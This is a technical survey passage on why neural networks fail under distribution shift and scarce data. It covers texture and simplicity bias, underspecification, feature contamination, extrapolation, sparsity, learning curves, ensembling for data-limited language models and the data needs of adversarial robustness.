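Texture in photographs is easy to detect and often predicts what the object is. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested how much convolutional networks (CNNs), then the standard image networks, depend on it in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a CNN.

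Networks' reliance on texture seems to come largely from the training data. A network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels ranks the right class among its top five guesses on 70% of ImageNet photos, so local detail reveals much about the class. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photos chose shape over texture 81% of the time.

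*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the finding. In the mixed images, the texture also covers the background, so there is more of it than of the shape, and it includes pieces of outline. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the parts of objects, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies on local shape.

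The two tests measure different things, because a network may follow texture when it conflicts with shape but still recognise objects without texture when there is no such conflict. Some of the accuracy lost on shuffled tiles may also come from their being unlike anything in the training data. But both papers found that the older networks depended more on small-scale detail than people do, and that training can change this. With a modern training recipe, the same ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy on the 6 by 6 test.

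### Simplicity bias

Networks may also use an easy feature when a better one is available. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made each image by placing a handwritten digit above a picture of a vehicle. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Either half is enough to tell the classes apart, and a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4% accuracy.

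Shah and colleagues tested which half of the image the trained networks used by replacing one half with the same half of a randomly chosen image. In all four architectures they tried, replacing the digits reduced the networks to guessing but replacing the vehicles changed nothing, so the networks had learned the digits and ignored the vehicles.

The digits were slightly more predictive, so this could still be ordinary error minimisation. A second experiment rules that out. Here the simple feature separates the classes with a single cut but is right only 95% of the time. The complex features are always right, but they arrange the classes in seven alternating bands, so a classifier needs six cuts. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. When Shah and colleagues removed it, the same networks learned the complex features and scored 100%. The networks therefore had enough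 data and capacity to learn the better features, but the easier one kept them from doing so.

This tendency to learn the easiest predictive feature is called simplicity bias, and it may be a shared cause of all three failures. It lowered accuracy on the training distribution in the second experiment. It would make a network fail under shift whenever the easiest feature is spurious. It also helps attackers, who need to change only one feature, whereas they would have to change many at once to fool a classifier that used every feature. In the stacked pictures, Shah and colleagues found a single small change that fooled a network on many images, and 99.3% of that change was in the digits.

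Adversarial training did not remove the bias. In the artificial tasks it made networks combine several simple features, which gave some protection, but they still ignored all the complex ones.

Shah and colleagues present the link to real failures as a conjecture, and the features in their experiments are much more cleanly separated than those in photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) defined the bias rigorously in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* and established it for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm when one group's examples are more complex for the network than another's, even if the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

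### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that networks trained in the same way often fail in different ways, which simplicity bias alone does not explain. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the training distribution but differ elsewhere.

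One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, in which $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta-1/D$, and early data can reveal only this rate. An epidemic with $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$. But at the peak, 30% of the population is infected in the first epidemic and less than 5% in the second. Fitting the model to the first few weeks of data may give either answer, depending on where the search for $\beta$ and $D$ starts.

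D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 neural networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training photos. The networks' mean accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary test photos, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated photos, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary photos barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

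Medical and language models behaved similarly. Ten networks that detect eye disease differed more from one another on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on images from familiar cameras. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge how similar two sentences are. All the versions scored between 0.87 and 0.90, but the correlation between a version's gender associations for jobs and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

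Underspecification can explain why networks differ without explaining why they all get worse. Even an unusually good ResNet-50 lost about 50 points on the pixelated photos, a drop far larger than the differences between seeds. D'Amour and colleagues regard their test as conservative because changing the seed explores only a small part of what training could produce. Underspecification fits the tumour results better, because models that were equally accurate at the training hospitals differed widely in accuracy at the new one.

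In a simplified type of network that they could analyse mathematically, D'Amour and colleagues found a small shift of all the inputs that tripled one network's error but barely affected another with the same in-distribution error and different random weights. By contrast, if simplicity bias leads networks to learn the same easy feature, they should be vulnerable to the same attacks. Consistent with this, Shah and colleagues found that nearly the same attack worked on different architectures in their artificial tasks.

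### Feature contamination

A feature can make a network generalise worse outside its training distribution even if the feature is uncorrelated with the label. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the network's units. The usual unit, a ReLU, outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. When the output is zero for a training example, that example has no effect on the unit's weights.

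Suppose that half the photos show cows and half show camels, and that grass is equally common behind both. Let $z$ be the amount of grass in a photo, which averages 0.5 for each animal. Early in training, some units come to respond to cows and stay at zero for camels. For such a unit, each step changes the weight on grass in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf 1_{\text{cow}}-\mathbf 1_{\text{camel}})\;\mathbf 1_{\text{active}}\;z\big]$$

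where each $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. Cows contribute ½ × 0.5 = 0.25. Camels would contribute −0.25 and cancel this out, but the unit is inactive for them, so they contribute nothing. The weight on grass grows at every step, though grass carries no information about the animal. In a purely linear network every unit is always active and the two contributions cancel. Zhang and colleagues prove that linear networks don't learn such features in their setting, while two-layer ReLU networks do.

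This does no harm on the training distribution, because the photos always contain about the same amount of grass. If new photos have very different backgrounds, the unit's total can drop below zero. The unit then outputs zero, and whatever it had learned about the shape of cows is lost too.

Collecting photos in which each animal appears equally often on each background removes a spurious correlation. The argument above already assumes such photos, so collecting them does not remove contamination.

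Zhang and colleagues also looked for evidence in large networks, using CLIP, which handles natural shifts unusually well. They trained a new network of the same design to reproduce CLIP's internal representation of each training image. The copy did about as well as CLIP on ID data, but on shifted versions of ImageNet it gained only about half of CLIP's advantage in effective robustness, and it did worse still on camera-trap photos. Spurious correlations in CLIP's representations can't easily explain the gap, because they should affect the copy and the original alike.

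Contamination could explain why the trained copies of CLIP fail to match it under distribution shift, but so could underspecification, since many networks can match CLIP on the training images and differ from it elsewhere. Some more direct evidence points towards contamination. Units in the trained copies respond to a few classes and stay near zero for most others, as the theory requires. When Zhang and colleagues added red pixels, unrelated to the label, around CIFAR-10 images, the colour visibly affected the features that a ResNet learned. But the proof covers only two-layer networks, two classes and a shift that reverses the sign of every background feature.

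### Extrapolation in a straight line

The graph of a ReLU unit is a straight line with one bend, so a network of these units is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. Outside the range of the training data, there are no examples to make the network bend again, so it generally continues along its last straight piece.

Such a network, trained on $y=x^2$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, fits a chain of short straight pieces to the curve. The slope of the curve at $x=1$ is 2, so the last piece, which continues past $x=1$, roughly follows the line $2x-1$. The network therefore predicts about 5 instead of 9 at $x=3$, and about 19 instead of 100 at $x=10$.

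More data from the same range barely improves predictions outside it. With ten line segments of equal width joining points on the curve, the largest error between −1 and 1 is 0.01, and the prediction at $x=3$ is 4.6. With a hundred segments, the largest error falls to 0.0001, but the prediction only rises to 4.96.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind with $x^2$ on the range from −3 to 3. Smoother units did not solve the problem. A network of GELUs, which are common in language models, also ended in straight lines and returned about 1,100 at $x=200$ instead of 40,000. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off at about 20.

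A ReLU network trained on $y=|x|$, which is two straight lines joined at zero, extrapolates correctly to any distance if the training range includes the bend. This suggests that failure depends on whether the network can represent the true function exactly. The training data must also include every bend, so a network trained on three teeth of a sawtooth won't produce the fourth.

How much this matters for photographs is less clear, because images from a new hospital have brightness values in the same range as the old ones. Rocha and colleagues discuss a study by Kang and colleagues, who tested eight shifted datasets and found that networks with high-dimensional inputs tend to fall back on a constant prediction, close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. Rocha and colleagues therefore restrict their claim about predictions that keep growing in a straight line to networks that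 predict unbounded numbers and have no normalisation layers to keep internal values in a fixed range.

### Goodman's riddle and sparsity

Since networks can fail on a new distribution in so many ways, why do they ever succeed? The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a version of this question in 1946. Something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far is equally good evidence that emeralds are green and that they are grue. Whether "grue" seems needlessly complicated depends on which words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030, then green) as basic words would need a date to define "green".

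*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) restates the riddle for networks. Suppose the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photo of cats and dogs. A network could learn to tell cats from dogs, or it could learn a rule that does this when the pixel is red and swaps the two answers when it is not. Both rules fit the training data equally well, yet nobody expects a real network to call cats dogs because one pixel is yellow.

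Their answer is sparsity, meaning dependence on few features. The sensible rule uses only the animal, while the grue-like rule uses the animal and the pixel. This requires that the world come already divided into features, which is how they respond to Goodman's point about language. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The true rule depends on at most $k$ of the $N$ features.
- The learned rule also depends on at most $k$ features, and it gets every training example right.
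- The features that either rule uses have the same joint distribution in training and in testing. All other features may change in any way.

Then, with probability at least $1-\eta$, every such learned rule has an error of at most $\gamma$ on the new distribution, provided the number of training examples satisfies

$$n\;\ge\;C\,\frac{d+k\log N}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{1}{\eta\gamma}$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the rules on $k$ features are. Irrelevant features have little effect, because going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the term $k\log N$.

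The third assumption has to cover the features of the learned rule as well as those of the true rule. If $k$ is 2, the grue-like rule is allowed and fits the training data perfectly. The theorem then gives no guarantee for photos with a yellow pixel, because a feature that the rule uses has changed.

A second version of the theorem requires only that the two distributions overlap on these features, so it applies to a problem like Waterbirds. Birds on the "wrong" background make up 5% of the training images and half of the test images, so they are a tenth as common in training. A learner that finds a sparse rule fitting every training image then needs a little more than ten times as many examples. If the training set had no exceptions at all, a rule using only the background would be as sparse as a rule using only the bird, and the theorem would give no reason to prefer either. The theorem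 also doesn't provide a way to find a sparse rule, and the Waterbirds network presumably didn't find one, because it fitted every exception in training and still failed on 40% of new images in its worst group.

Aaronson and colleagues tried the idea on US census data, using logistic regression, a simple linear method, rather than a neural network. They trained the model to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000, then tested it on Texans. They varied a penalty that controls how many of the 711 data columns the model uses. Accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8% with about 100 columns and fell to 77.3% with about 700. On held-out Californians, these two models scored 87.5% and 87.6%, so a test in California alone would not have shown the difference.

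## What small training sets do to a network

The sparsity guarantee of Aaronson and colleagues only holds if there are enough training examples. With too few, a huge number of rules fit the data perfectly. For example, ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 inputs. If 100 of these have labels, each of the other 924 could take either label, so $2^{924}$ different rules fit the training data.

A chance regularity can mislead a network even if it doesn't match every label. Suppose neck length is a weak but real clue that matches the label on 60% of animal photos, and the photos also have a thousand coin-flip features like those in the earlier example. In a training set of 100 photos, about 57 of these irrelevant features will match the label, or its opposite, at least 60 times. A network that uses every clue as strong as neck length will therefore use mostly false ones. In a training set of 1,000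 photos, almost certainly none of the irrelevant features will reach 60%.

### Learning curves

As the training set grows, a network's error on new data from the same distribution often follows a power law:

$$\text{error}(n)\approx a\,n^{-b}+c$$

Here $c$ is the error that remains however much data there is, for example because some labels are wrong. The rest, $a\,n^{-b}$, is the reducible error. Halving it takes $2^{1/b}$ times as much training data, which is 16 times as much if $b$ is ¼. With that $b$, $a=1$ and $c=0.02$, a network trained on 10,000 photos has an error rate of 12%. It needs 160,000 photos to reach 7%, and 2.56 million to reach 4.5%.

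Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) warn in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* against treating these curves as laws of nature. The exponent can depend on how researchers prepare the data and train the network, and the power-law shape may partly come from how they fit the curves. The formula also describes only ordinary error on the training distribution, and networks need even more data to resist adversarial attacks.

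### Double descent

A larger network can fit a small sample in even more ways, and up to a point it generalises worse. Lavie and colleagues illustrate this by fitting a sum of $p$ polynomials of increasing degree to $n$ noisy points. With very few polynomials, the sum can't follow the true curve. As $p$ grows, the error on new points falls, then rises as the sum starts to follow the noise. The error peaks when $p$ equals $n$, where only one combination passes through all the training points, and that combination tends to swing wildly between them. Beyond the peak the error falls again, which is known as double descent.

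Past the peak, infinitely many combinations of coefficients fit every training point, so the result depends on which one the training method finds. In this kind of problem, gradient descent starting from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. For example, suppose the only training example has a value of 10 for feature A, 1 for feature B and a target of 10. Coefficients of 1 for A and 0 for B fit it exactly, and so do 0 for A and 10 for B. The smallest coefficients that fit are about 0.99 and 0.10, so A supplies 9.9 of the 10 and B only 0.1. In the polynomial example, the smooth low-degree polynomials correspond to A. They account for most of the curve, and the high-degree ones contribute little beyond fitting the noise.

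The same reasoning applies almost unchanged to extremely wide networks whose internal features barely change in training. Ordinary networks do change their features, and theory explains them less completely. Choosing the smallest coefficients favours strong features, which need not be core features. If A is the background and B is the animal, the resulting model relies on the background.

Despite double descent, a larger model can still do worse when data is scarce. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models on only 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With standard settings, the loss on new text rose after too many passes through the training text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes for each.

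The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The best setting for the larger models was about thirty times the usual one. With it, loss fell steadily as models grew, following

$$L(N)=\frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}+3.43$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. This fits earlier theory, in which well-tuned regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions, such as weight decay) removes the peak. By the formula, a model with 300 million parameters has a loss of 3.60, one with 1.4 billion has 3.47, and an infinitely large one would still have 3.43.

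### Whether scarcity and shift compound

If a small training set merely makes a network less accurate, its accuracies on the original and shifted data should fit the same line as those of other networks. Miller and colleagues found this on several shifts besides the CIFAR-10 one described earlier, including satellite images taken later than the training images.

On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10, a network with 95% accuracy on the original test photos gets about 87.9% on the new ones, and a network with 90% gets about 79.4%. If a smaller training set moves a network along the line from the first point to the second, its accuracy falls by 5 percentage points on the original photos and 8.5 on the new ones. The smaller training set therefore increases the accuracy lost to the shift, but the network is no more fragile than any other network with 90% accuracy.

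Miller and colleagues mostly trained networks from scratch, but people with few labels usually start from a pretrained network. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) froze pretrained networks and trained a classifier on top of each. Their training sets contained 1, 5 or about 13 ImageNet photos per class, roughly 1,400 to 26,000 camera-trap photos of wildlife, or 3,000 to 30,000 tumour tissue images.

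The table shows accuracy for equally large vision transformers (a newer kind of image network than CNNs), averaged over the three training-set sizes. The wildlife and tumour scores are averages of the accuracy on each class. MSN and DINO pretrain a network on ImageNet photos without their labels, by training it to produce matching outputs for different views of the same photo. CLIP was trained on about 400 million captioned images and can classify photos given only the names of the classes.

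| Pretrained network | ImageNet ID | ImageNet OOD | Wildlife ID | Wildlife OOD | Tumours ID | Tumours OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSN | 61.4 | 22.8 | 24.8 | 19.7 | 86.4 | 78.8 |
| DINO | 56.7 | 22.0 | 27.4 | 19.8 | 86.9 | 84.3 |
| ImageNet with labels | – | – | 22.3 | 18.6 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| CLIP, with a classifier trained on the few labels | 50.8 | 27.5 | 23.8 | 19.1 | 84.9 | 77.3 |
| CLIP, class names only | 67.9 | 57.4 | 9.7 | 16.8 | 50.5 | 51.6 |

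On ImageNet, CLIP did far better with a classifier based on class names than with one trained from random weights on a few labels. The trained classifier scored 17 points lower on ordinary photos and 30 points lower on shifted ones, so the small training set did more damage under shift. On the tumour images, though, class names alone were no better than guessing, and DINO held up best. A smaller version of DINO reached 85.1% at the new hospital. MSN, DINO and CLIP scored about the same on wildlife images from new cameras.

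Singh and colleagues also fitted a single curve relating ID to OOD accuracy for the standard pretrained networks across all training-set sizes. It fitted well on ImageNet ($R^2$ of 0.94) and on wildlife (0.96), which suggests that networks trained on few labels follow the same relationship as those trained on many. On tumours, where Miller and colleagues had already found that the linear relationship failed, $R^2$ was 0.50.

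Many of the methods tested for making fine-tuned networks more robust worked on ImageNet but failed on the other datasets, or worked only with the full training set. Only WiSE-FT applied to CLIP helped on all three datasets with both small and full training sets. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original network with those of the fine-tuned one. With full training sets, it improved accuracy on shifted data over a fine-tuned MSN by 16.4 points on ImageNet, 4.8 on wildlife and 14.2 on tumours. On the tumour images, however, it helped at every training-set size only when the mixing weight was 1. In the usual definition of the method, that means using the fine-tuned weights alone, so the averaging itself probably didn't cause the improvement there.

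Wenzel and colleagues found that with the full training sets, retraining a whole pretrained network was better on most tasks than retraining only its last layer. With 10 examples per class, retraining only the last layer was better on 40% of tasks, and it did especially well on shifted data. This is probably because it leaves more of what the network learned in pretraining intact. Altering the training images at random also tended to help more when data were scarce, though not consistently with 100 examples per class. Wenzel and colleagues left the few-shot networks out of their plots of OOD against ID accuracy, so the four patterns they found may not hold for those networks.

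Physics offers a cleaner test because researchers can choose exactly what shifts. In *Out-of-distribution generalization of deep-learning surrogates for 2D PDE-generated dynamics*, Nguyen and Sandfeld (2026) trained networks to imitate slow physical simulations, with 100 simulations per system. The laws of physics stayed the same in testing, but some of the starting states looked very different. For one system, in which two chemicals react and spread, the networks were trained on random starting states and then tested on lines and blobs.

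Each network predicted 100 steps, taking its own predictions as input for the next ones, so early errors could grow. The data ran from −1 to 1. A U-Net, a convolutional network that combines fine and coarse detail, had an average error of 0.028 on familiar starting states and about 0.04 on the new ones. A vision transformer's predictions had already diverged on familiar states, with an error of 9.1, which rose to 67 and 206 on the new ones. The shift thus did little harm to the U-Net, which had learned the system well from 100 simulations, but made the vision transformer's poor predictions far worse.

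In a separate test on defects in crystals, the U-Net needed only about 20 simulations to get close to its lowest error. Nguyen and Sandfeld tested it only on familiar starting states, so 20 may not be enough for unfamiliar ones.

### Getting more from few labels

Pretraining is the most common remedy for scarce data. Bain, Rashidi and Chrastil (2026), in *Pairwise Learning Increases Data Efficiency in Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to estimate people's ages from photos, and their results give a rough idea of how much data pretraining can save. A network pretrained on ImageNet was off by an average of 6.0 years after training on 1,000 faces. A smaller network without pretraining needed 4,000 faces to do about as well, at 5.9 years. The comparison is loose because the two networks also had different designs and test sets.

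Semi-supervised learning combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. MSN, for example, trained on ImageNet's photos without labels, and its classifier then averaged 61.4% accuracy with at most about 13 labelled photos for each of 1,000 classes. Learning without labels can also help on other tasks. DINO scored 5.1 points higher on wildlife and 3.6 higher on tumours than the network pretrained on ImageNet's labels, but only a little over 1 point higher on the shifted version of each.

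Built-in symmetries replace data with knowledge. A mirror image of a camel is still a camel, so one can average a network's outputs for a photo $x$ and its mirror image $x'$:

$$\bar f(x)=\tfrac12\big(f(x)+f(x')\big)$$

In the earlier example, a network was trained on forty photos in which all the camels faced left. If it used only the direction the animal faced, it would return 1 for a photo and 0 for its mirror image, or the reverse, and the average of the two outputs would always be ½. That rule can no longer lower the training loss, so training has to find another. Lavie and colleagues note that, for the usual kinds of loss, the loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the two separate predictions.

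Architectures can also build a symmetry into every layer. In one comparison that Lavie and colleagues discuss, this greatly reduced the constant $a$ in front of the power law but slightly worsened the exponent $b$. When data are scarce, the smaller constant matters more than the worse exponent. If $b$ stayed at ¼, halving $a$ would have the same effect as using sixteen times the data. But the task must actually have the symmetry. Handwritten letters don't have mirror symmetry, for example, because mirroring a "b" turns it into a "d".

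It can be hard to tell how much a built-in symmetry contributes. Nguyen and Sandfeld simulate systems in a space that wraps around, so whatever leaves on the right comes back on the left. Each layer of their U-Net builds this in by filling in the edges of the image with values from the opposite side. But three of the four models it was compared with also allow for the wrap-around, so this can't by itself explain why the U-Net did better. Convolutions are also based on the assumption that nearby points matter most, which suits these systems.

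Bain and colleagues get more training examples from the same labels by pairing faces. They train a network to predict which of two faces is older. A hundred faces make 4,950 pairs, and each label is used in 99 of them. To estimate the age of a new face, the network compares it with faces of known age. The estimate is the age at which the network's prediction of which face is older is least certain.

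After ordinary training on 100 faces, the network predicted an age close to the average for nearly everyone, with a mean error of 22.6 years. Pairwise training spread the estimates out and reduced the error to 13.9 years. It also had the lower average error across five repeated runs. But Bain and colleagues used the test set to decide when to stop training, which makes both methods look more accurate than they are. In some of the larger experiments, the reference faces also included the other test faces with their true ages.

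Pairwise training also helped a network sort photos into ten classes. The network learned to tell whether two photos showed the same kind of object. This method beat ordinary training with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labelled photos, but not with 100. The paper gives the largest gain as 5.2% in one place and 8.3 percentage points in another. Bain and colleagues didn't test any distribution shift.

Pretrained networks like TabPFN are designed for small tables, such as a few hundred patients with a dozen measurements each. TabPFN was trained on a very large number of artificial tables, from which it learned how columns tend to relate to one another. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. The pretraining helps only to the extent that the real table resembles the artificial ones.

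### Language models that run out of text

Language models now face a shortage of training text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%. The obvious response is to train on the same text repeatedly. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating text for up to four passes is almost as good as training on new text, but the benefit of further passes fades quickly.

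*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that the best number of passes falls as models and datasets grow, so four is not right in every case. For models of up to 600 million parameters with little text, training on paraphrases beat repeating the original text. The fitted formula predicts that paraphrasing stops helping for models of 7 billion parameters or more with plenty of text, but this extrapolates from smaller models.

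Kim and colleagues got better results by training several models on the same 200 million tokens and averaging their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the 3.43 that their formula predicts for a single infinitely large model. One explanation, from earlier theoretical work, is that a single network tends to learn only one of several useful features, and networks with different random seeds learn different ones. The variation between seeds, which D'Amour and colleagues treated as a danger, helps the ensemble. The models that worked best in a large ensemble had overfitted more than would be ideal for a single model.

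Standard training would need an estimated 5.17 times as much text to match an ensemble of unlimited models, each of unlimited size. Nobody can train such an ensemble, but much of the benefit is available with less compute. A single model with 300 million parameters, trained to imitate an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. In a test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens outperformed ordinary training on 73 billion.

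Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, take this further by training a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. They raise and lower the learning rate in cycles and save a copy of the model at the end of each. After the first few cycles, each copy also learns to match the predictions of the one before it. They then use a small set of held-out text to choose each copy's weight in the final average. After a total of 960 passes, the combined model did as well on new text as a standard model trained on about 12.9 times as much data. Most of this gain comes from ensembling in general, since eight separately trained models had already matched a standard model trained on about 10 times as much data, with 256 passes.

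These results mainly concern new text from the same source as the training text. Mandal and colleagues also tested their models on three sets of science and common-sense questions, where average accuracy was 64.4% for the eight separate models and 66.0% for the new method. The standard error on each set was about one percentage point, so this improvement is much less certain than the one on web text.

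## Why resisting attacks takes more training data

A training set can be large enough to teach a network to classify ordinary photos but too small to teach it to resist attacks. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found this on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. After adversarial training, their network correctly classified almost all of its training images even under attack. On new images, its accuracy was 87% without an attack but only 47% with one.

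### The Gaussian model

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this can happen in a very simple setting. There are two equally common classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$. An input consists of $d$ numbers, and it equals $y\theta$ plus random noise, where $\theta$ is a fixed vector of length $\sqrt d$ that the learner doesn't know. The noise in each number follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, which is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. An attacker may change every number by up to $\varepsilon$. Their theorem has three parts:

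- One example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, with high probability.
- For budgets between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy.
- When the noise is of order $d^{1/4}$, no learning method can do noticeably better than guessing under attack with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples.

Each "about" omits a constant factor. For a fixed budget, the number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, while one example is still enough for clean accuracy.

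To see why, take $d=3072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Let every coordinate of $\theta$ be 1 or −1, and let $\sigma=d^{1/4}/2\approx3.72$. The learner multiplies each training example by its label and averages the results to get the weights $w$. It then classifies a new input $x$ by the sign of $w\cdot x$, so it is right when the score $y\,(w\cdot x)$ is positive.

The attacker's best move is to change every number by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score. This costs $\varepsilon|w_i|$ for each weight, or $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ in total, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' sizes. The two accuracies are then

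$$\text{clean}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)\qquad\text{robust}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the bell-curve function from the probit scale. The table gives typical values for $\varepsilon=0.5$.

| Examples averaged | Average size of a weight | Average score | Lost to the attack | Spread of the score | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
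|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.08 | 3,072 | 4,726 | 795 | 99.99% | 2% |
| 3 | 1.90 | 3,072 | 2,914 | 489 | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 5 | 1.56 | 3,072 | 2,398 | 401 | nearly 100% | 95% |
| $w=\theta$ | 1 | 3,072 | 1,536 | 206 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With one example, about 39% of the weights have the wrong sign. This does little harm on clean inputs, because the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in a new input, and the errors mostly cancel over 3,072 numbers. They don't cancel under attack, because the attacker gains from every weight in proportion to its size, whether that size comes from $\theta$ or from noise. The noise from a single example makes the average weight three times as large as it should be, so the attack does three times as much damage. Averaging more examples shrinks the noise and so reduces the damage.

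The gap widens with the number of dimensions. If $d$ is a hundred times larger and the noise grows as $d^{1/4}$, one example still gives over 99.9% clean accuracy, but robust accuracy passes 50% only with 27 examples, compared with three before. The gap also depends on the budget. With 3,072 dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.25$, one example gives about 81% robust accuracy.

These figures apply only to averaging. To cover every possible method, Schmidt and colleagues treat each coordinate of $\theta$ as a random draw from a standard bell curve and let $\bar z$ be the best estimate of $\theta$ from the training examples. Given only those examples, new inputs of one class are scattered around $\bar z$ and those of the other around $-\bar z$, with the same spread. The attacker subtracts $\bar z$ from inputs of the first class and adds it to inputs of the second. Both classes are then scattered around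 zero in the same way, so every classifier is wrong half the time on average.

This attack is allowed as long as no coordinate of $\bar z$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. A typical coordinate has size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, which is small when there are few examples and a lot of noise. With more examples, the estimate moves away from zero until the attacker can no longer cancel it. The $\log d$ in the theorem appears because even the largest of the $d$ coordinates must be no larger than $\varepsilon$.

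This proof rules nothing out in the worked example, because with one example and 3,072 dimensions the largest coordinate of $\bar z$ is typically almost 1, about twice the budget. At this noise level and budget, the proof excludes learning from a single example only above about 100,000 dimensions. A method other than averaging might therefore do better than 2% here.

The attack in the proof moves all inputs of a class by the same amount, so it is also a distribution shift. It works against every learning method, so the attacker needs to know the training examples but not the classifier. In this model, a training set that is too small therefore leaves every classifier vulnerable both to attacks and to the worst small shift. An accidental shift would do much less harm, as in the toy model of Miller and colleagues, because its direction would be almost perpendicular to $\bar z$.

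### Data without the gap

The gap depends on the attack budget and the type of data. In the Gaussian model, it disappears for budgets below $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$, which is about 0.034 for 3,072 dimensions. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every number is either 1 or −1 and matches the class pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for clean accuracy, and linear classifiers need many more to resist attacks. But rounding every number to the nearer of 1 and −1 before classifying undoes any attack with a budget below 1, so one example is then enough for robustness too.

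The pixels of MNIST digits are nearly all black or white, so rounding them should help a network resist attacks. When Schmidt and colleagues built a similar thresholding step into a network, the network needed far fewer MNIST training images to become robust. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colours take many intermediate values. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

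These experiments are consistent with the theorem, but they don't show that photographs behave like the Gaussian model. A network may also fail under attack because it uses the wrong features, and more data might fix that for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary image networks usually improve or hold steady when training continues after they have fitted the training set, but adversarially trained networks get worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured accuracy on attacked test images throughout training. This accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. They named this effect robust overfitting.

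It also appeared on SVHN, CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR with 100 classes) and ImageNet. When Rice and colleagues continued training publicly released robust networks on ImageNet, robust accuracy against $\ell_\infty$ attacks dropped from 37.3% to 14.5%.

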